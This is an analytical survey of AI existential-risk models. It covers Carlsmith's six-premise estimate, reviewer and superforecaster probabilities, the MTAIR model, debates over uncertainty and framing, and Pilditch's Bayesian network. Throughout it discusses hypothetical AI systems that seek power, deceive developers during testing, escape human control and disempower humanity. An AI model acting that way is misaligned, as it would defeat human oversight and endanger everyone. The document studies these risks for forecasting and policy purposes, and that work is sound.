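*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts that mainly covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, with some discussion of loss of control. It describes both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of the main parameters as contested. It also reports no consensus on which kind of model, such as a fault tree or Bayesian network, suits a given AI risk.

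Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The shared inspection tool is a smaller example of the same problem. Modelling these connections is difficult because the number of pairs that might be related grows from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten, and each relationship needs an estimate that experts may not be able to give.

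Workshop participants also suspected that many models give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A sceptic can answer that a model may omit a necessary step, which would make its total too high. Nobody can settle this by checking the models against past catastrophes, as insurers do with flood models, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened.

The participants mostly expected the field to use several models instead of looking for a single correct one. Agreement between models with different structures is a reason for more confidence, and when the models disagree, the modeller can look for the assumption responsible. Two models might give very different estimates of the total risk but still rank precautions in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs.

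### Asking experts for the answer directly

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, whom the SaferAI team addressed as Fabien, doubted that multiplying many small estimates was worthwhile. He guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if someone described the new AI system to them and asked how much damage it would cause in a year. An expert answering that question can allow for effects the model leaves out, such as far more people attempting attacks if they become very profitable, or defenders spending more on security if losses become severe. He still wanted experts to explain their predictions, with explicit models if they liked, so others could check the reasoning.

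The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that groups reach consensus on them more readily. It cited a textbook on eliciting probabilities, which refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 that favour breaking a question into parts. The team conceded that those results might not apply to its own models, and it wasn't sure that the gain from better answers would outweigh the errors introduced by combining them. It also favoured this approach because a direct estimate of the risk doesn't show which factors the risk comes from, and so can't show which precautions would help most.

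Fabien thought easy consensus was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on all the parts but disagree on the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the parts to the total, and the organisers' choice of model hides this. The team answered that the experts might instead be imagining different scenarios when they estimate the total, and that narrow questions help to prevent this. It agreed that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they were static.

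Nobody in the exchange had tested the two methods against each other on AI risk. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' direct guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts do not have to ask for them as probabilities. The SaferAI team hoped eventually to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where its models were unrealistic, but had not done so because cybersecurity experts' time was scarce and expensive. It was taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control, so its numerical models did not cover the kind of catastrophe in ASI-PATH.

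Collecting both would also help locate cruxes. Suppose two experts agree that there will be 1,000 attempted attacks a year, that 2 per cent will succeed, and that each success will cost $1 million. The model gives expected damage of $20 million. When asked directly for the total, one expert says $20 million and the other says $200 million, because she expects early successes to attract many more attackers. Asking for totals reveals this disagreement, which the narrow questions missed, but the totals alone would not explain it.

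## Six-step probability estimates and where reviewers differ

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for concern into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them together. Two groups later estimated probabilities for the same premises, so readers can compare the estimates step by step.

### The six premises

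The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that they plan using fairly accurate models of what they would gain from having power over humans.

Every premise has a deadline of 2070, and every probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

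| Short name | Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
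| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65 per cent for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He gave incentives 80 per cent because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. The other 20 per cent mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks instead, much as Eric Drexler expects.

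Carlsmith found the premise about alignment difficulty the hardest to think about. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But the premise only concerns situations the system will actually meet, and developers can limit those. He also thought ordinary tests would reveal many faults before deployment, unless the system was actively deceiving its developers. However, developers may overestimate how well they can control a profitable system, or may knowingly take a risk because a competitor would.

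If alignment is difficult in this sense, people are probably building dangerous systems that they are tempted to use, so Carlsmith put the probability of high-impact failures at 65 per cent. He did not go higher mainly because smaller accidents would probably come first and prompt a response. The threshold for high impact is a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is still very far from disempowering everyone, and he put the chance of failures escalating that far at 40 per cent. He said he had not thought much about the last premise.

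He added a percentage point or two to the product to cover power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that lacks one of the APS properties. When he tried low and high estimates at every step, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues selected for being worried about it.

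In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, without saying which premises had changed or why. Shorter timelines alone cannot explain the increase, because even certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise the original product only to 7.9 per cent. He must have become more worried about a later step or about scenarios outside the six premises.

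### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, among others, to review a draft of the report. Its questionnaire asked for objections as well as probabilities, and described the probabilities as only a "loose sense" of how reviewers regarded each claim. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is dated 10 August, and the collection appeared that December as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in 2023, bringing the number of public reviews to twelve. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published with the others.

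In the table, "product" is a reviewer's six answers multiplied together, and "own total" is the overall probability listed for that reviewer. A dash means there is no separate number.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
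| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | – | >77% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
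| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
| Median | 70% | 80% | 57.5% | 65% | 50% | 85% | 3.5% | 2.75% |

The working model that MTAIR members published in 2023 gives the median among the reviewers as 9.15 per cent, but the median of the nine products in the table is 3.5 per cent. The higher figure probably comes from taking the median for each premise and then multiplying those medians, which gives 8.9 per cent with the numbers above.

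As with averages, the result depends on whether one takes the median before or after multiplying. The anonymous software engineer's total, for instance, is low because of one answer, 10 per cent for high-impact failures, which the median for that premise does not show.

### Reviewers who changed the structure

Soares is the clearest case of a reviewer who did not accept the six steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought that number much too low. He gave 85 per cent for timelines and 95 per cent for a premise similar to alignment difficulty, conditional only on timelines. He gave 95 per cent for a catastrophe if both were true. Multiplying the three estimates gives 77 per cent.

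Merging Carlsmith's steps to match Soares's still allows a rough comparison. Carlsmith's answers for incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 32 per cent, and his last three answers to 25 per cent. Soares's estimates are therefore higher by a factor of 1.3 on timelines, about 3 on incentives and alignment difficulty, and nearly 4 on the last three steps, so the two disagree most about what happens once people have dangerous systems. But Soares did not separate a trillion-dollar accident from the disempowerment of humanity, so his numbers cannot be used to tell which of these steps he and Carlsmith disagree about. One of his objections was that very few systems would be capable enough to cause enormous damage and still weak enough for people to correct, which would make the two steps nearly the same event.

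Wallace gave no number for the last premise, and the anonymous computer scientist gave none for alignment difficulty. Other reviewers answered every question but objected to the structure. Kokotajlo's total of 65 per cent is one and a half times the product of his estimates for the individual steps, and he was among those who worried that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the result too low.

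### Comparing two reviewers by ratios

For reviewers who did answer the same questions, dividing one person's estimate by the other's at each step shows how much that step contributes to their disagreement. If the two totals are T and U, and the answers are t₁ to t₆ and u₁ to u₆, then

T / U = (t₁/u₁) × (t₂/u₂) × … × (t₆/u₆).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each step has a share of the whole:

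share of step i = log(tᵢ/uᵢ) / log(T/U).

Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's. The comparison comes out as follows.

| Step | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 18% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 37% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
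| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 5% |
| Total | 30% | 0.4% | 74 | 100% |

Alignment difficulty is the largest source of disagreement, but agreeing on it would not close the gap. If Garfinkel adopted Lifland's estimate for it, his total would rise from 0.4 to 2 per cent. If he also adopted Lifland's estimates for timelines and disempowerment, it would reach about 12 per cent, still well below Lifland's 30. The 74-fold difference between their totals comes mostly from four moderate differences in the same direction, rather than from a fundamental conflict.

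Garfinkel's comments in *Alignment report reviewer questions* help explain his low estimate for alignment difficulty. He was least convinced by the report's claim that AI systems with almost any goal will have a reason to seek power. He was also wary of describing alignment as giving a system the right "objectives". He thought it might matter a lot whether the system was a single network or many separate parts. Engineering on the scale of the International Space Station involves thousands of people and many pieces of software, so an AI that automates it may resemble an institution more than a mind. Garfinkel was more optimistic about a world in which any tendency to seek power emerges only from how the parts interact. Carlsmith replied that he was too, but that much of the useful thinking might still happen inside the parts.

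Some of the difference over disempowerment may come from the wording. Garfinkel wrote that he had no clear idea of what the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity would look like, and asked whether it would include the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulations of human brains come to run the economy. Carlsmith answered that this depended on whether the emulations counted as human and how far people had intended the change, and he accepted that some versions were borderline. If Lifland had a broader idea of disempowerment in mind, the ratio of 2.7 partly reflects a difference in definitions, and we cannot tell from the estimates how much of it reflects different beliefs about AI.

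### Large disagreements and hidden ones

Thorstad, a philosopher, gave a total more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's original 5 per cent. Most of the difference comes from alignment difficulty, where his estimate is 400 times lower, and disempowerment, where it is 80 times lower. Together these make a factor of 32,000. He gave slightly higher probabilities than Carlsmith to powerful AI arriving soon and to the final premise, so persuading him that timelines are short would not close the gap.

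In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separated three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He wrote that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system can be misaligned in a trivial way, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He argued that the usual evidence, which comes mostly from simple systems that learned the wrong goal in games and similar tasks, does not show that advanced systems would be misaligned badly enough to accept the end of human control.

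He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it replied that it would not. That is weak evidence, since a system's description of what it would do may differ from what it does. The more general argument is better. Showing that nobody has established a premise is a good reason to doubt an estimate of 40 per cent, but it doesn't make the premise as unlikely as one in a thousand.

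Wallace and the anonymous software engineer, by contrast, both gave a total of 2 per cent but disagreed about the premises, which a survey that asked only for totals would have missed. The engineer's estimate for timelines is nine times Wallace's, while Wallace's estimate for high-impact failures is nine and a half times the engineer's. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 but very dangerous if they arrived and alignment proved difficult. The engineer thought they would almost certainly be feasible, and trusted early warnings to prevent a major failure. News that APS systems were about to arrive should therefore alarm Wallace much more than the engineer. If both became certain of the timelines premise and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to about 20 per cent, while the engineer's would hardly move.

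### Where the reviewers as a group disagreed

MTAIR's 2023 model also included a graph of how widely the reviewers' answers varied. The accompanying article said that the answers on timelines were spread almost evenly, and that reviewers nearly agreed the final premise was almost certain. The table supports the claim about timelines, with answers from 10 per cent to above 99 per cent, but only partly supports the claim about the final premise. Five of the ten answers on that premise are 90 per cent or higher, but four are between 50 and 80 per cent, and the anonymous computer scientist's is far below 0.1 per cent. The reviewers' spreadsheet marks that last answer as a possible misreading.

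A step can have a wide spread in percentage points without being the main source of disagreement about the total. The next table compares the highest and lowest answers from the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who answered all six questions.

| Step | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Incentives | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 80% | 5.3 |
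| High-impact failures | 10% | 90% | 9.0 |
| Disempowerment | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 98% | 2.0 |

Without the software engineer's answer, the ratio for high-impact failures falls to 2.3. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment therefore divided this group more reliably, and Thorstad gave his extreme answers on those two steps. Timelines mattered less than the wide spread suggests. The group largely agreed about incentives.

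### The superforecasters' answers

Most of the reviewers already knew the debate. To get estimates from people outside it, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. These are generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions.

Twenty-one superforecasters read Carlsmith's report and answered almost the same questionnaire as the reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. They first answered alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where these and other superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their estimates. It reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

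| Step | Reviewers' median | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Reviewers divided by May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 57.5% | 50% | 58% | 1.0 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 13.5% | 5% | 10 |
| Catastrophe | 85% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.1 |
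| Product of the medians | 8.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 43 |
| Median of own totals | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% | 2.75 |

The superforecasters rated APS systems at least as likely as the reviewers did, and alignment just as difficult. The two groups differed over what happens after people deploy dangerous systems, and most of all over disempowerment. The typical superforecaster in 2023 thought that even if failures cost a trillion dollars, there was only a one in twenty chance that humanity would permanently lose control. So the disagreement is mainly about how well people and institutions respond to a disaster, and evidence about AI's abilities would do little to resolve it.

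The overall gap between the groups depends on how it is calculated. Multiplying each group's median answers for the six steps gives results that differ by a factor of 43, but the medians of the totals people gave differ by a factor of less than three. Some of the superforecasters' answers look inconsistent. One of them, an AI expert, gave six answers that multiply to 0.4 per cent, but answered 15 per cent both for the total and for disempowerment. Another's six answers multiply to less than 0.01 per cent, but their total and their answer for disempowerment were both 5 per cent. The disempowerment question asks how likely disempowerment would be if all the earlier premises were true, and these two may have read it as asking how likely disempowerment is overall. If so, their low numbers for that step mean something different from Carlsmith's.

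The superforecasters disagreed about the final premise even more than the reviewers did. Their answers in 2022 ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent. The median was 20 per cent among those classed as AI experts and 95 per cent among the others. The groups are small, but the difference is too large to say that the superforecasters agreed the premise was nearly certain. Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a matter of ethics. Two people could predict the same future and answer differently because one thinks that AI systems might do good with the power they had taken.

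Carlsmith said the results had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but had not changed it much. He had not found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far their record on short-term questions carried over to forecasts for 2070. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### Questions written in 2021

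All these estimates are for questions worded in 2021, with damage measured in 2021 dollars. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Carlsmith explained that "advanced" meant powerful by the standards of the world at that time. An APS system might therefore have little power in a later world where everyone has stronger defences. Anyone answering today has to decide whether to keep the old standard, which could affect their estimates for high-impact failures and disempowerment as well as for timelines.

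The superforecasters' estimates varied greatly with the definition of advanced AI. They gave an 80 per cent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. An APS system needs to excel at only some important tasks, but Carlsmith doubted that this difference in definition justified such a large gap.

The estimates also depend on the 2070 deadline. Someone who expects APS systems in 2060 and a slow loss of control over the following thirty years would give a low estimate for disempowerment by 2070, despite being very worried about the outcome. The superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 at 6 per cent if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. They gave that condition a 40 per cent chance, which implies a 2.4 per cent chance of both, more than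 twice their total for the six premises. The two questions cover different events, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference.

Thorstad kept the 2070 deadline in his 2026 restatement of the argument, but he presented the six premises as unconditional claims, so readers could not simply multiply their probabilities. For example, the unconditional probability of disempowerment already accounts for the chance that nobody ever builds an APS system, and multiplying it by the probability for timelines would count that chance twice.

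## How uncertainty and framing change the estimates

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, giving each as a single number although he was unsure of them all. The working model that MTAIR members published in 2023 keeps his six premises but lets a user replace each number with a range. Ranges are easy to misread because the same uncertainty can seem to make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how one summarises the result and words the premises.

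### Inputs and weights in the 2023 model

The user sets six sliders, one for each premise, with a deadline in mind. The deadline is not part of the calculation, so a user who changes the deadline has to adjust the sliders too. The user can also select Carlsmith's answers, any reviewer's answers or the reviewers' medians, and compare the results.

The model then adds meta-uncertainty by fitting a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise. It works with the logarithm of the odds,

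logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

and assumes that this quantity follows a bell curve, which makes the distribution of p "logit-normal". The method keeps every probability between 0 and 1, and it treats 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent as far apart. The user chooses the middle of each curve, and the reviewers' disagreement can set its width. A Monte Carlo simulation then multiplies draws from the six curves.

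The article that accompanied the model reports that, using the reviewers' medians as the middle values, about 10 per cent of experts would put the risk above 17 per cent and about 5 per cent would put it above 27 per cent. A later passage says that half would put the risk below 1 per cent and 10 per cent would put it above 15 per cent, which does not match the earlier 17 per cent. It does not specify a different setting that would explain the difference.

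Both figures describe simulated experts, not real people. Of the nine reviewers who answered all six questions, only three gave answers that multiply to less than 1 per cent, and two gave answers that multiply to more than 17 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that the model draws each answer separately, so it can create an imaginary expert who combines Kokotajlo's answer on timelines with Thorstad's on disempowerment.

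The model also has inputs for the "outside view", which means judging a prediction by comparing it with similar cases instead of working through its steps. The article discusses five such comparisons.

| Comparison | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A second species | Humans displaced less intelligent animals, so a more intelligent AI may displace humans |
| Earlier arguments for existential risk | Predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, even when the arguments were detailed |
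| The most important century | Any given century is unlikely to be the most important, but economic growth is now too fast to last, so this period may be unusual |
| The record of futurism | Forecasts are unreliable when the forecasters get no feedback |
| Predictions about new technology | People often overestimate how much a technology will transform society |

One reason to expect errors in predictions of catastrophe is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, so someone who reads it as a prediction will be too pessimistic, because people may act on it.

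The model has two simple inputs for the outside view, each from 0 for no risk to 1 for certain catastrophe. The user decides how much weight to give these inputs, Carlsmith's argument and each expert. Suppose Carlsmith's argument gives 5 per cent, the outside view gives 1 per cent, and the user gives the argument three times as much weight. A plain weighted average is then 4 per cent. Participants in the workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give 3 per cent. Including the outside view can count the same doubt twice, since a reviewer may already have lowered an answer because such predictions usually fail.

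Some of the modellers had seen this approach settle a dispute in California, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan for disused oil platforms after a model focused their discussion on specific assumptions and options. With AI risk, however, one expert may estimate 15 per cent where another estimates 80, and some experts do not accept the model's structure.

### Whether uncertainty lowers the risk

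In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates claimed that a proper treatment of uncertainty makes the risk look much lower. Bates, a health economist, posted it under the name Froolow to compete for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. The essay used a survey of 42 readers of LessWrong and similar sites, who answered questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions were conditional on AGI being invented and covered only a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI.

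A simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Its central figure was 1.6 per cent, and more than half of its results were below 3 per cent. An estimate that ignored the spread of answers came to 18.7 per cent.

The figure fell because a high estimate for one step cannot make up for a low estimate for another when the probabilities are multiplied. Four steps at 60 per cent followed by one at 10 per cent give 1.3 per cent, and a sixth step at 100 per cent would not raise the result.

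The team behind the 2023 model replied that the median had fallen but the mean had not, and that a decision depends on the mean. To see the difference, suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The two are independent, so the four combinations below are equally likely. The last column uses the same numbers for a different case, in which each is the probability that a safeguard holds, and catastrophe comes unless both hold.

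| First factor | Second factor | Catastrophe if both things go wrong | Catastrophe unless both safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Mean | | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Median | | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Someone certain that every factor was exactly 0.5 would get 0.25 and 0.75, the same as the two means. Uncertainty therefore doesn't change either mean here, but it lowers one median and raises the other. Someone betting on the first catastrophe should use a probability of 0.25, because that is how often it would happen across the four cases. For the headline figure, Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 0.125 here, half the correct betting probability.

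The same thing happens in the 2023 model. When a user starts with Carlsmith's numbers and widens the ranges, the median falls from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. The mean falls very slightly, and only because the model holds the median of each input fixed rather than its mean.

Bates had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens. It works there because the question is whether the number of other civilisations is zero, so the low end of the range matters rather than the average. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. But for the risk of a catastrophe, the probability that matters is the average over all the possibilities.

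A better argument in the essay for studying the spread is that when the true risk may be either very low or very high, it is very useful to find out which. In the two-factor example, learning the first factor would change the estimate from 0.25 to either 0.05 or 0.45. In the survey, the most useful question to resolve was whether an AI that seeks power could go on to disempower humanity. Self-described experts also differed most from the other respondents on this question.

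Different kinds of uncertainty can produce the same spread of survey answers. For example, a quarter of respondents might think alignment is easy and the rest think it is hopeless. They may disagree about a fixed fact that nobody can change, in which case safety research would achieve little. Or they may be guessing whether the first developers will have competent safety teams, which people could influence.

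### Answers that belong together

The reply about the mean assumes that the factors are independent. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, is positive if x tends to be high when y is high. The 2023 model leaves the covariance out, although its makers doubted that it was really zero.

Suppose one person answers 0.1 to all six of Carlsmith's questions and another answers 0.99 to all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives estimates of one in a million and 94 per cent, with a mean of 47 per cent. If a computer instead picks each of the six answers at random from one of the two people, the mean estimate falls to 2.6 per cent, even though neither person has changed an answer.

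The effect is smaller with real answers but still large. Multiplying each of the nine reviewers' answers together and then averaging the products gives about 11 per cent. Averaging their answers to each question first and then multiplying, which is equivalent to drawing the answers independently, gives 5.6 per cent. In the 2022 survey, keeping each respondent's answers together raised the mean from 9.6 to 17.3 per cent and the headline figure from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent. Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection to the method but did not think it overturned the main conclusion.

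Whether to mix different people's answers depends on why pessimists are pessimistic at every step. If they share a belief about AI, such as that capabilities will jump suddenly, that belief bears on several premises, and mixing removes the connection between their answers. If they are just gloomy by temperament, mixing may remove an error. We can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right.

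### Must several things go wrong, or several go right?

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, in that catastrophe requires all six premises to be true. Soares thinks catastrophe is disjunctive, since several things have to go right for humanity to survive and a failure in any of them is enough for disaster.

If a person's probabilities are exact, restating each of Carlsmith's premises as a negative doesn't change the total, because each new probability is one minus the old one. Soares's requirements are a different list of events, however, and people who answer cautiously will get very different totals from the two lists. Someone who gives 80 per cent to each of six things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen puts the risk at 26 per cent, but giving 80 per cent to each of six things that must go right to avoid one puts it at 74 per cent.

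The strongest argument for Carlsmith's framing is that people have many ways to respond and don't need to know in advance which will work. If there were five independent ways to stop a dangerous system, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one worked. A model that requires a clear path to complete safety excludes the possibility that people get by without one. Humanity got through the Cold War without meeting a list of conditions for avoiding nuclear war.

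Soares's strongest argument starts from the number of developers building AI. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a system that nobody could stop, the chance that at least one would do so is 65 per cent. Preventing this permanently would require someone to build an aligned system and use it to end the danger before another developer released an unstoppable one. Soares also thinks that alignment is extremely hard and that capabilities will advance too quickly for people to respond, so he does not expect the five independent defences to exist.

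The framings therefore differ over whether there are many ways for a catastrophe to happen or many ways to prevent one. A table of values can't show this difference, because its list of events has to be fixed before anyone can fill it in. In the 2023 model, a reviewer who would not accept Carlsmith's steps appears as "Null", so the comparison has no values where the disagreement about structure is greatest.

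The modellers thought people should also be uncertain about the framing. They suggested building a second model in which survival requires several successes, or shortening Carlsmith's chain to three steps: when people build AGI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AGI takes over. A shorter chain is less likely to omit a route to catastrophe, but it gives less information about where two people disagree. Workshop participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but warned that just switching to the opposite structure would replace one bias with another.

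### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's "survival stories" describe four ways humanity might escape destruction by AI: a technical barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the AI's goals are safe, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe occurs only if all four layers of protection fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

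In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argued that even a person with no information should not give the last layer, oversight, an even chance of success. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if people can align it, but oversight matters only once alignment has failed. If half of the methods of oversight depend on alignment, the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 9.4 per cent. This is an increase of half, though Grossi gives it as a third. Including methods that depend on a ban raises the probability to 10.4 per cent.

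Unknown safeguards have the opposite effect. One extra layer with an even chance of success halves the original figure to 3.1 per cent, and four such layers reduce it to 0.39 per cent. Nobody knows how many of these layers exist. The range from 0.39 to 10.4 per cent comes entirely from different ways of dividing up what is unknown, not from evidence about AI.

The layers can also interfere with each other. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an accident frightens people into banning AI research, but a powerful system eventually appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. Researchers then have only outdated methods for controlling it, so the failed ban has made oversight less likely to work. A list of yes-or-no layers does not represent this effect.

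### Pilditch's network

A Bayesian network can represent some of these connections. Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inference problems, built one for the Future Fund's prize. It uses estimates from Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, and arguments from Bostrom and others. It has eleven nodes and starts from five claims, whose probabilities change over time.

| Starting claim | Probability by 2070 |
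|---|---|
| It is feasible and affordable to build an AGI | 65% |
| There is a workable design with the capacity to plan and escape control | 65% |
| Developers cannot recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% |
| Users do not understand the system they put the AGI into | 40% |
| That system would give an AGI the means to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% |

Three of the five intermediate nodes follow the logic of a criminal trial. A misaligned goal is the motive, power over the surrounding system is the means, and the ability to escape human control is the opportunity. The other two are whether people have an incentive to build and deploy the AGI, and whether they succeed in building it. All five lead to the last node, catastrophe, whose probability table has thirty-two entries. Thirty are zero because, in the model, catastrophe requires motive, means, opportunity and an actual AGI.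 If all four are present, the probability of catastrophe is 95 per cent when people have an incentive to deploy the AGI and 10 per cent when they do not.

The network accounts for causes that two events share, which simply multiplying their probabilities would miss. With the central values for 2070, a misaligned goal and an escape from control each have a probability of 0.44. The network gives a probability of 0.31 for both, compared with 0.20 if they were independent, because both require a workable design and both are more likely if users don't understand the system around the AGI.

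Pilditch ran the network 10,000 times for each date, using a range of values for each uncertain input. The estimated risk was 1.7 per cent by 2070 (with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points) and 6.5 per cent by 2100. If people have built an AGI by 2070, the 2070 estimate rises to 5.3 per cent.

Changing one node at a time shows which disagreements would matter. On the central values, the risk by 2070 is about 2.9 per cent if developers cannot recognise the dangerous features and 0.2 per cent if they can. The difference is large because Pilditch assumed, in the table for incentives, that if developers know an AGI is misaligned and uncontrollable, there is only a 1 per cent chance that they will still have an incentive to build and deploy it. A reader who expects competition to make developers reckless would want to change that entry first. Replacing the 20 per cent probability of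 vulnerable surroundings with certainty would multiply the overall risk by five, to about 8 per cent, and Pilditch strongly recommended more research on this vulnerability.

The network does not resolve the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares, because its last step still requires several things to go wrong together. It also leaves out how one year's events affect the next. How a model handles timing can also change its estimate. In a follow-up to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the estimated risk fell by about a third when either the solution to alignment or the catastrophe could come first.

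### Conditions for a model that could test the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that after about twenty years of discussion nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world. An MTAIR member thought the 2023 model plausibly was one, because it sets out the causal steps, and analysts normally rely on expert judgment and war games for political questions such as how governments would respond.

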